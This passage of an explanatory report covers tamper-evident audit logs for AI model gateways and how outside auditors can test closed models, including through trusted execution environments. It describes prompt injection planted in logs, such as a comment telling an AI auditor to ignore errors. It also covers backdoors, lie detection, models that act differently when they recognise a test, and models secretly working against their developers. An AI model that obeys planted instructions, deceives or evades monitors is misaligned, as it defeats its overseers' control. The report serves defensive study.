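30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

The service in the earlier example, which sent about 500 million answers a day, would fill this tree in just over two days. In a hash chain with hashes of the same size, an average proof would be about 17 gigabytes.

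A related proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the operator has only added to the log. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses these proofs. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies the system's second version, gives the example of a log that grows from four entries to seven. An auditor who has kept the old root needs only one more hash, which covers the three new entries. If the old root and this hash combine to give the new root, the first four entries have not changed. For a log of 2³⁰ entries, a consistency proof contains at most 31 hashes.

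The method is fast enough for a large service. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures. A service that gives 500 million answers a day would need to log an average of about 5,800 a second.

But the proofs only expose tampering if someone asks for them. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can change the entries under it. Auditors can check roots at random, which makes repeated tampering very likely to be noticed. If they check one root in 100, an operator who tampers with 500 roots has about a 0.7% chance of escaping every check.

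### Events that never reach the log

A Merkle tree can't reveal a missing event if the gateway never recorded it, because no earlier hash contradicts the log. Certificate Transparency partly solves this with receipts. When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp that commits the log to adding the certificate within a set time. After that, anyone who holds the timestamp can request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't produce one, the timestamp is evidence that the log failed to add the certificate as promised.

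A gateway could attach a similar receipt to every answer. An honest customer could then prove in a dispute that it had sent a request. But a hostile client has no reason to report that its requests are missing from the log, and if an employee suppresses an accomplice's entries, neither of them will disclose the receipts.

The provider therefore needs a second count from a system that the employee doesn't control. Suppose the inference servers count 10 million answers in an hour, but the log has only 9,999,400 entries. Then 600 answers went unrecorded, though the totals don't show who was responsible. Crashes and retries will also cause small differences, so the provider has to learn how large a gap is normal. If a separate machine gives each request a sequence number before the gateway handles it, investigators can see which entries are missing.

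Even two counts miss an engineer who runs the model on a copy of the weights outside the cluster. A complete log depends on Anderson's requirement that no path bypasses the checkpoint, and no logging method can guarantee that requirement is met.

### What outside witnesses add

The provider signs its own roots, so it could build and sign a second tree that omits some embarrassing entries, then show one version to a regulator and keep the other for itself. Laurie and colleagues say that a misbehaving log can evade their auditing methods by showing different versions to different people, but they leave the remedy outside their specification.

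A witness is an outside party that countersigns a new root only if it is consistent with every root from that log that the witness signed before. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. Ruling out a second version takes several, with a rule that a root counts only if at least N of M witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots then need N signatures each, so the number of witnesses that must have signed both is at least:

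2N − M

With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 12, nine witnesses would have to break the rules. The threshold also reduces availability, because no new root is valid if four witnesses are offline.

This calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 devices with custodians around the world, but acknowledges that one team, TrustFabric, is behind all of them. Software can also miscount confirmations. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in verification software that users could set to require confirmation from several logs. The software did not check that the confirmations came from different logs, so one compromised log could meet the whole requirement. As with client accounts, the number of signatures means little until someone establishes how many parties are behind them.

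Witnesses receive only the root, the number of entries and a consistency proof, so they don't need to see any prompts. The number of entries reveals how busy the service is, but a provider can disguise this by adding dummy entries. Because witnesses don't see the contents of entries, they can't tell whether an entry is true or whether the gateway left something out.

Witnesses also can't detect changes made to entries before the first root covering them is published. If a provider publishes a root once a day, an intruder has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries. Publishing every minute reduces that to a minute. Auditors should also check the date on the witnesses' signatures. Valsorda at first left this check out of his monitoring tool, so a dishonest log operator could have hidden recent entries by presenting an old root.

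### Who may read the log

The gateway needs to add log entries but not read them. The log store can give it a credential that only allows adding entries and a public key for encrypting them, while another machine holds the private key. An intruder on the gateway can then write false entries but can't read previously logged prompts. Different people should run the gateway and administer the store, because one person who did both could misuse the gateway and erase the evidence.

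Investigators should reach the log through a gateway of its own:

1. The investigator names a case and asks for particular accounts, dates and fields.
2. The query gateway returns the entries with clients' names replaced by codes and without prompts or answers.
3. If the investigator needs names or text, a second person from another team has to approve. The permission expires after a set time.
4. The query gateway records the question, the approval and the number of entries before it shows any results.

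Schneier and Kelsey's design can use encryption to enforce some limits on which log entries a reviewer can read. Each entry's encryption key depends partly on the entry's type, and the trusted machine gives a reviewer keys only for permitted types. If a reviewer with access to billing records claimed that an entry containing a prompt was a billing record, the trusted machine would compute a key for a billing record, which would not open the entry.

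Redaction software can remove card numbers because they have a fixed format, but it can miss prompts that identify someone without naming them, for example by describing an illness and a job in a small town. Redacted text should therefore still count as confidential.

A regulator can use the same query gateway. With each entry, the provider can supply an inclusion proof and a witnessed root, which show that the entry is genuine without revealing the rest of the log. They don't show that the provider has handed over everything relevant. Crosby and Wallach address this with flags. Suppose the gateway flags every request that its weapons classifier refuses. Each branch of the tree then records whether any entry below it is flagged, and the hashes cover these records, so the regulator can detect when the provider leaves a flagged entry out of its results. This works only if the gateway set the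 flags correctly.

The record of searches should go to someone who does not carry them out, such as a privacy officer. Schneier and Kelsey likewise expect reviewers to keep authenticated logs of their own and undergo regular audits. The record is also sensitive because it shows whom the provider suspects.

### Flooding and planted text

An attacker can try to fill the log with worthless entries. This may make the important ones hard to find, push out older ones if the store overwrites them, or run up the provider's costs. Suppose an attacker without a valid key sends 10,000 requests a second, each with 100 kilobytes of junk. If the gateway logged them in full, it would store 86 terabytes a day. A 200-byte summary of each would take about 173 gigabytes. The gateway can reduce this further by summarising the first few refused requests from each address and only counting the rest.

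Certificate Transparency has a similar rule. Anyone may submit a certificate to a log, but the log accepts only certificates that trace back to an issuer on its list of accepted issuers. This keeps out large numbers of spurious certificates.

If a flood of entries overwhelms the log, the provider must either stop the service, which gives an attacker an easy way to shut it down, or continue without records. The provider can make this choice separately for each function. Access to the weights and to the most dangerous capabilities should stop when logging stops. Ordinary requests can continue for a while with their entries held in the local buffer.

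An attacker can also aim a prompt at whoever later reads the log. The simplest way is to include a line break followed by text that looks like a new entry, perhaps one that blames another account. Valsorda's first version put each field on its own line, so his server rejected any email address containing a line break. Gateways can't reject prompts that contain line breaks, because these are normal, but they can store each field's length in front of it so that nothing inside a prompt can end the entry. The program that displays the log should treat all client text as plain characters and never run code in it.

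Some content is harmful even to store. Valsorda worried that someone might disguise an offensive message as an encryption key and so put it permanently in his log. He therefore logged only hashes of the keys and kept the keys themselves in an ordinary database, from which he could delete them. A model provider could face the same problem with prompts that contain illegal images or stolen medical records. If it keeps prompts outside its main log, it can delete them too.

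AI systems will probably do much of the first reading of logs that gain hundreds of millions of entries a day, and an attacker can put instructions to those systems in the entries. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor inspects an organisation's private files, and the organisation could plant a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron concludes that the auditor can't avoid reading such text without doing its job worse. The system instead keeps a signed hash chain of everything the auditor read, so the planted comment remains as evidence. This may deter an organisation with a reputation to lose, but an anonymous client with a stolen key has little reason to care about leaving evidence.

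Bicakci's design screens proposals for hidden characters and phrases that resemble instructions, and records what it finds instead of silently removing it. An AI system that reads logs can do the same, because an attempt to manipulate it is a sign of a hostile client. The provider should also limit what the system can do if it is deceived. Sorting log entries does not require permission to delete them, close cases or contact clients. Simple alarms based on counts should run separately, since no wording in a prompt can change them.

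### What repeated questions reveal

Someone who is allowed to see only totals can still learn about individuals. Suppose an analyst asks how many clients sent requests about a certain virus, and the answer is 41. The analyst then asks the same question with one company excluded and gets 40. The difference shows that this company asked about the virus.

A query budget limits the number of questions. In Rowstron's system, an outsider questions the AI auditor, which can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An outsider could use it to extract a secret key by asking whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on. A choice among four answers carries at most 2 bits, so with 40 questions the outsider learns at most:

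40 × 2 = 80 bits

A budget of 80 bits per session is too small to reveal a 256-bit key, but four sessions would allow 320 bits. The budget therefore has to carry over between sessions for each person or organisation, and people who work together have to share one. It also limits only the amount of information revealed, not how sensitive it is, and a single bit can reveal whether a company is under investigation.

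Differential privacy limits how much any one client's records can affect the answers. A method of answering questions is ε-differentially private if the following holds for any two logs that differ only in one client's records, and for any set of possible answers S:

P(first log gives an answer in S) ≤ e^ε × P(second log gives an answer in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a count of clients who did something, adding or removing one client changes the true answer by at most 1, so the query gateway can meet the definition by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε.

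With ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and no answer is more than 1.65 times as likely with the company in the log as without it. The analyst might get 43 and 38 instead of 41 and 40. The difference between two such answers has a standard deviation of 4, so the analyst learns very little about the company.

If the gateway added fresh noise each time, the analyst could ask both questions 100 times and average the answers. The standard deviation of the difference would fall to 0.4, and the missing company would be fairly easy to detect. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up ε over all the answers. If the provider limits the sum to 1, the gateway can answer two questions at 0.5 each and then refuses any more. Analysts who might share their results need a common limit, which one hostile analyst could use up. For routine statistics, the provider can avoid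 this by publishing one set of noisy totals for everyone.

Differential privacy works less well for counts of requests, because one client may have sent 10,000 of them. Hiding that client would take 10,000 times as much noise, unless the provider counts only the first few requests from each client. Noisy totals suit researchers and public reports, but they don't help an investigator find the one account that used a stolen key, because the noise hides individual accounts. The investigator needs the real entries and the approvals that go with them.

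### How long to keep the log

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that employers use to screen job applicants and safety components of certain regulated products. *Article 19* requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, especially those on data protection, provide otherwise.

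Both duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those that belong to regulated products. They apply to high-risk systems, so offering a general-purpose model through an API does not by itself trigger them. If another company builds a hiring tool on that model, that company will usually be the provider of the high-risk system, but it may not control the logs at the model's gateway. Neither article requires a Merkle tree or outside witnesses.

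Six months of logs is not enough to investigate the slowest attacks. In the earlier example, an intruder needed 375 days to steal compressed weights through text. A provider that discovered the theft on the last day, with only six months of logs, would be missing the logs from the first half of the attack, which would probably have shown how the intruder got in. The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 describes distillation campaigns that go back to late 2024.

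But if a provider keeps prompts for two years instead of one month, a thief who copies the log gets two years of customers' secrets. A provider can reduce this conflict by deleting the text sooner than the facts about each request. At 500 bytes per entry, two years of these facts for the service with 500 million answers a day would take about 183 terabytes, as much as six months of its answers. The facts would show which accounts acted together and when, but not what their users asked.

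Customers may also have a legal right to have their data deleted. Because prompts are kept in a separate store, the provider can delete them without changing the log. It can encrypt each client's text with a different key and destroy that key on request, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. If it also destroys the salt, nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about the prompt. The tree still verifies because it contains only hashes. The account details in the main log need similar treatment. For example, the log could identify each client by a code, and the provider could delete that client's line from a separate list matching codes to names.

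Deletion also gives a dishonest provider an excuse for withholding data. Valsorda warns that an operator who has lost the original data behind a hash looks the same as one who refuses to produce it. His server therefore saves the data before it adds the hash to the log. A model provider should do the same, and should record each deletion, the reason for it, and who approved it.

With Crosby and Wallach's tree, the provider can also prove that it has deleted only what the rules allow. The gateway could give each entry an expiry date, and each branch would store the latest date below it. Once that date passes, the provider can delete everything under the branch and keep only its hash and date. An auditor can then confirm that no entry was deleted early. Nobody can change a date after the gateway has written it, so if an investigation begins later, the provider has to copy the relevant entries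 elsewhere before they expire.

A hostile client may request deletion of its data to destroy evidence. European data-protection law allows a provider to refuse when it needs the data for legal claims, but a provider could abuse this exception by treating every customer as a suspect. The provider should suspend deletion only for named accounts in an open case, and someone outside the investigation should decide on a set date whether to continue the suspension.

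## Giving outside auditors deep access without releasing the weights

An audit log only records what people have done with a model, so an outside auditor has to test the model itself to find out what it could do under conditions nobody has tried. The most thorough tests need the kind of access that someone trying to steal the weights would also want.

### What black-box tests can miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only a model's answers can't examine it properly. There are far more possible prompts than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss a rare failure such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. When the service refuses a dangerous request, auditors can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter in front of it blocked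 the request. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access, auditors can search systematically for harmful prompts by calculating how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer. They can also look inside the model for the causes of a behaviour, and fine-tune it to see whether it still has dangerous abilities that its safety training only hides. This matters because a thief could remove that training. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and internal test results. Auditors who know what the developer has already tested can look for problems elsewhere.

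Some experiments support giving auditors deep access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite a contest to find a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and a team with only API access did not. But they also cite a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internal signals did only slightly better than detectors that didn't.

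*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because such access shows how the system behaves, works on any model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so it conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for developers, argues that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it difficult to check claims about loss of control. Apollo has a stake in this argument, since evaluators would receive that access.

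### The developers' objections

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks developers take in giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers learns how to get past them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to attackers. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

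Evaluations also take up employees' time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the forum's member developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and in addition to the developers' own.

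Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably deal with these problems. Their examples include confidentiality agreements, accounts that shut off automatically, escorts, on-site reading rooms and a staff member to coordinate the visit. The comparison works better for documents than for weights, because an auditor who breaks a confidentiality agreement may reveal a few secrets from memory, while one who copies the weights takes the whole model.

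Meta's LLaMA leak shows the risk of giving even vetted researchers a copy of a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023 without controls on access to the model or to its data and software. The full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

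### RUSI's risk ratings

Hurel and her co-authors wrote their report for RUSI after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It contains a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows part of the matrix.

| What the auditor can reach | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
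|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |
| Inference machines | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

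Even ordinary prompting gets one high rating, so a developer can't treat a black-box auditor as harmless. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall. For the inference machines, the highest ratings are for stolen credentials and for access that outlasts the audit, in two columns not shown here. Hurel and colleagues recommend that access expire automatically to address the second risk, and they assign every technical control on their list to developers alone.

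The ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents, and the paper calls them indicative. Google supported the project. The matrix does not cover access by government regulators, and it puts reading a few internal signals in the same row as reading all the weights. That grouping is too coarse for a developer designing an interface that allows the first and prevents the second.

### Four ways to let an auditor in

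Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", which lets an auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights. Based on their comparison of techniques, that is the only restriction on the auditor. No single arrangement provides this access without some drawback.

| Arrangement | What the auditor gains | What a hostile auditor could take | What an honest auditor has to trust |
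|---|---|---|---|
| API with relaxed limits | More queries, and versions without filters or refusals | Answers for distillation; ways past the safeguards | That the developer connected the right model |
| Grey-box interface | Token probabilities, selected internal signals, fine-tuning | The above, plus clues to the model's design | That the signals are genuine |
| Work on the developer's premises | Documents, code, conversations with staff, internal tools | Secrets the auditor can remember or smuggle out | That the developer isn't hiding anything relevant |
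| Secure evaluation environment | Tests run next to the weights, with only approved results leaving | Whatever fits into the results | The hardware and the environment's code |

An API with relaxed limits takes the least work to set up, because the gateway already exists and needs only a separate account with its own rules. A grey-box interface takes more work because the developer has to write and check every function, and each function adds something an attacker could misuse.

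An on-site audit can still be shallow if its terms are narrow. Goyal and colleagues describe how three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine access to the model with information about it, and match them to what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls "appropriate" access:

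- AL1 gives the evaluator answers and minimal information. It might suit a minor update, and matches the code's "best practice".
- AL2 adds some internal signals and substantial information. It might suit a large jump in capability, and matches "the state of the art".
- AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. It might suit a model whose release depends on the result, and matches the code's "more innovative" processes.

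The matching is the paper's own interpretation, because the code does not define the terms. The paper treats length of access separately, with periods ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. An evaluator with AL3 access for three days may learn less than one with AL2 access for a month.

### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues measured what an auditor gains from more access, more queries and more computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and ran each test 64 times for each combination of access, queries and computing power they tried. For the two detection tasks, they scored the probe by how well it told bad responses from honest ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

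| Audit task | Models audited | What deeper access added | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | More queries or a larger probe cut it by up to 0.10 |
| Detect a developer reporting the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | More queries, up to about 100 per model |
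| Detect a language model's lies | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Raised the score by 0.13 for one internal layer, and by 0.01 or less for each further layer | More examples, especially without internal access |

The first result makes sense because the difference in treatment is a difference between average outputs, and a black-box auditor can already see the outputs. An auditor checking for discrimination may therefore gain more from a higher rate limit than from access to the internals. The second task does need access to the internals, since a plausible false answer looks like a true one to an auditor who sees only outputs.

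In the lie detection task, more data partly made up for a lack of internal access. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal signals, 0.92 with 100 examples and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one internal layer. For Mistral, one of the four models, enough extra data fully made up for the missing layers.

With full access and all the data, the lie detector's average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind it scored close to chance, and deeper access made it slightly worse. An auditor can't know in advance how a model will deceive, so 0.67 is probably closer to what a real audit would achieve.

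These findings suggest that a useful grey-box interface could return very little data. The probe used only 256 numbers per reply, produced by averaging a layer's signals over the reply and reducing the result. At two bytes per number, 3,000 replies come to about 1.5 megabytes, less than a millionth of the size of the 3.6-terabyte model in the earlier example. A gateway could return these numbers without releasing the weights, but the auditor would depend on the developer to calculate them honestly.

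The study doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. Its classifiers had only five inputs each, and none of its tasks involved searching for a backdoor or fine-tuning a model to bring out hidden abilities, the tests that depend most on white-box access.

### How hardware can vouch for a test

A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes it possible to run an audit when neither side trusts the other with its files. The processor sets aside an isolated area and encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner and operating system can't read what is inside. When the area starts up, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hashes with a private key that never leaves the chip.

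This signed statement is the attestation. Someone elsewhere can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected. If both checks pass, they know that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software, but not whether the software has flaws or whether the test it runs is any good.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind for testing AI models. They set six goals:

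- The result identifies the exact model tested.
- It identifies the exact version of the audit.
- The weights and the test data stay secret.
- Anyone can inspect the environment's code and the published hashes.
- No data remains from one session to the next.
- Users can later check that an answer came from the audited model.

The threat model includes two attackers. One can intercept, alter or forge network traffic. The other controls the machine and can copy its memory, restore it to an earlier state or observe side effects of its computations. The model excludes attacks that only shut the system down.

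### One audit from loading to signed result

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a closed model produces toxic answers. The auditor has written a secret set of prompts and a program to score the replies, and the regulator has approved both. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The TEE starts from a published software image and generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It issues an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
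2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. They now know that only this environment, running this software, has the private key.
3. The developer encrypts the weights so that only the TEE can open them, and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the prompts and the scoring program.
4. The TEE decrypts both uploads and computes their hashes.
5. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area within the TEE, so that malicious code in either upload can't alter the hashes or the result.
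6. The scoring program produces one overall result, such as "2.4% of replies were toxic".
7. The TEE signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the prompts and the program, and publishes it in a public log.

The environment keeps the auditor's prompts hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the auditor. A hostile auditor could write a scoring program that hides part of the weights in the result, but if the result must be a percentage with two decimal places, it has only 10,001 possible values and can carry about 13 bits. The environment should therefore fix the format of the result and limit how often an auditor can repeat the test.

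An audit is of little use to customers if the developer sells a different model from the one tested. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the public service also runs in a TEE, which does not start if the hash of the loaded model differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to that model and its audit result.

### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. These enclaves run on ordinary processors, not AI chips, and have limited memory, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits per parameter. They sent 500 prompts for each of three tests.

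| | Compressed model in the TEE | Uncompressed model on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these prices, the audit cost about 48 times as much in the TEE as on the AI chip. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the cost on an ordinary processor without a TEE. At 1.84 tokens per second, writing 500 answers of 500 tokens would take about 38 hours, compared with about 21 minutes on the AI chip.

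The researchers expect a system on AI chips with TEE support to cost perhaps five times as much as normal inference. Even the prototype's overhead might be acceptable for a test that a company runs once per release. Model size is the bigger obstacle. According to the researchers, the AI chips they considered couldn't run a protected model across several chips at once, and a frontier model needs many.

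Compression also weakens the result. The TEE can prove that it made the small model from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. The difference in toxicity was tiny, but the compressed model's accuracy in answering questions was 7.5 percentage points lower. A compressed model could pass an audit for dangerous knowledge that the full model would fail.

### Attacks on TEEs

Researchers have broken the isolation of TEEs several times, and Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of attack. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as timing or patterns in the encrypted memory. In an active attack, the attacker disturbs the protected software while it runs. In memory aliasing, which De Meulemeester and others described in 2025, a memory module reports more capacity than it has, so two addresses lead to the same physical cell. The attacker can then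 use one address to interfere with data that the processor protects at the other.

Because an attestation identifies the software that a TEE loaded, everyone can stop accepting versions with known flaws. This protects later audits, but a developer can't recover weights that have already leaked. Schnabl and colleagues say isolation and memory encryption keep a physical attacker out, but these attacks show that this protection lasts only until someone finds a new flaw.

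It therefore matters who hosts the machine. If the developer hosts it, a broken TEE could let the developer read the test questions or forge a result. If the auditor hosts it, the weights are at risk. A neutral data centre reduces both dangers, as long as neither side can bribe its staff. Large cloud companies are awkward choices because they also sell AI models.

Running the same audit on TEEs from several makers makes a result harder to forge but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three TEEs, independently of the others. Someone who accepts a result only if all three agree would accept a forged one about once in 8,000 audits. But the weights leak if any of the three breaks, and the chance of that is about 14%. For very valuable weights, one TEE in a well-guarded building may be better.

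### Distrust in both directions

Most arguments about auditors' access concern what the auditor might steal. The developer can also cheat, or make a mistake such as connecting an older version of the model, and guarding against that requires a different mechanism from preventing theft.

| Worry | What addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor copies the weights | An interface or TEE that never releases them | Small leaks through results; broken hardware |
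| The auditor reveals secrets or safeguard flaws | Need-to-know access, confidentiality agreements | Nobody can make a person forget |
| The auditor, or a thief with the auditor's key, misuses an unguarded model | Hardware-bound keys, session logs, automatic expiry | Harm during the permitted period |
| The developer presents a different model | A hash of the tested weights, checked against the public service | The public service must be checkable too |
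| The developer learns the test questions | Encrypted questions that only the TEE can open | A broken TEE; hints in the published results |
| The model behaves differently because it recognises a test | Examination of internal signals, training records and real use | No method catches this reliably |

An ordinary API gateway logs every prompt, so the developer can read the auditor's test questions. The auditor can use new questions each time, but then results for two models are hard to compare. The gateway could instead encrypt the auditor's prompts with a key that a third party holds, and decrypt them only if there is evidence of misuse. The developer would keep a record for investigations without seeing the test, but the developer's classifiers would have to run inside a TEE or stay off for that account.

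Inference verification could show whether the public service uses the audited model, without the whole service having to run in TEEs. An auditor with secure access to the audited weights could recompute a sample of public answers using the logged seeds and look for mismatches. This would reveal that the service is using a different model only if the developer doesn't know in advance which answers the auditor will choose.

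Documents and code need a similar commitment. In Rowstron's system, described earlier, the organisation computes a hash of every file before the questions begin, and the AI auditor stops if a file it receives doesn't match its hash. The organisation therefore can't change a file after seeing the questions, though it can leave out an embarrassing file from the start. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, and included wrong codebases to check that it rejected them. The prototype sent material to a large outside model for analysis, which an AI developer would be unlikely to accept if a competitor ran that model.

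*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors rely less on what the company tells them as the levels rise, and at AAL-4 they can rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. It says that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no auditor today can rule out a determined attempt at deception.

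Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access in proportion to the level of the audit, including access to staff, records of decisions and the use of computing power. For the most sensitive material, they suggest showing it on site to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after the developer changes the model. Several coauthors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

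### What regulators can demand

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model when a provider's documents don't settle whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is not clear whether the Commission has used the power yet.

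The law specifies who may request access but not how to make that access safe or reliable. An API for the Commission would raise the same doubts as any other API about which model it serves. The Commission would also need to protect its keys at least as well as a private auditor would, because a spy who stole them would get whatever access the Commission had.

In Europe, the code of practice commits the companies that sign it to give private evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. In the United States, access is mostly voluntary, and the duty to report incidents is narrow. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger California's reporting rule, which covers mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

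### Have the companies kept their September pledges?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord on outside auditing. By late November, Anthropic had carried out its pledge with one organisation, and OpenAI had partly carried out its own.

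Anthropic announced in mid-October that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

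METR is the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Press reports differ on whether METR can see details of the models' architecture. Infobae says that employees may not share these details, customer data or legally privileged information with METR, which would prevent it from examining how the models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes these as categories that Anthropic can remove from publications, in which case METR may see the architecture but not publish it.

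Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners in large banks. Those examiners have legal powers, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

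OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator receives only what its assessment needs. This access can still be deep, since OpenAI's list of what it may include covers unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Security specialists recommend limiting each team to what its task requires, but under these terms OpenAI helps decide what that is.

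Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could work secretly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. It will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has already happened in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

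This rule matters because employees often know what the documents leave out. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, embedded evaluators will learn less from staff, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct.

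## The case for a single gate and its limits

Customers, employees and auditors all need some access to a closed model, and the developer has to decide whether they should all come through the same gate. The argument for a single gate has three premises:

1. All traffic passes through it, so no request escapes the rules.
2. One place is easier to harden and inspect than several.
3. One log shows everything that anyone has done.

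If these premises all hold, a single gate improves security. A company with five entrances has to keep five sets of login rules up to date, and an attacker only has to get past the weakest set. But in practice each premise is only partly true.

### Paths around the gate

Developers create most of the paths around their own gate, usually for good reasons.

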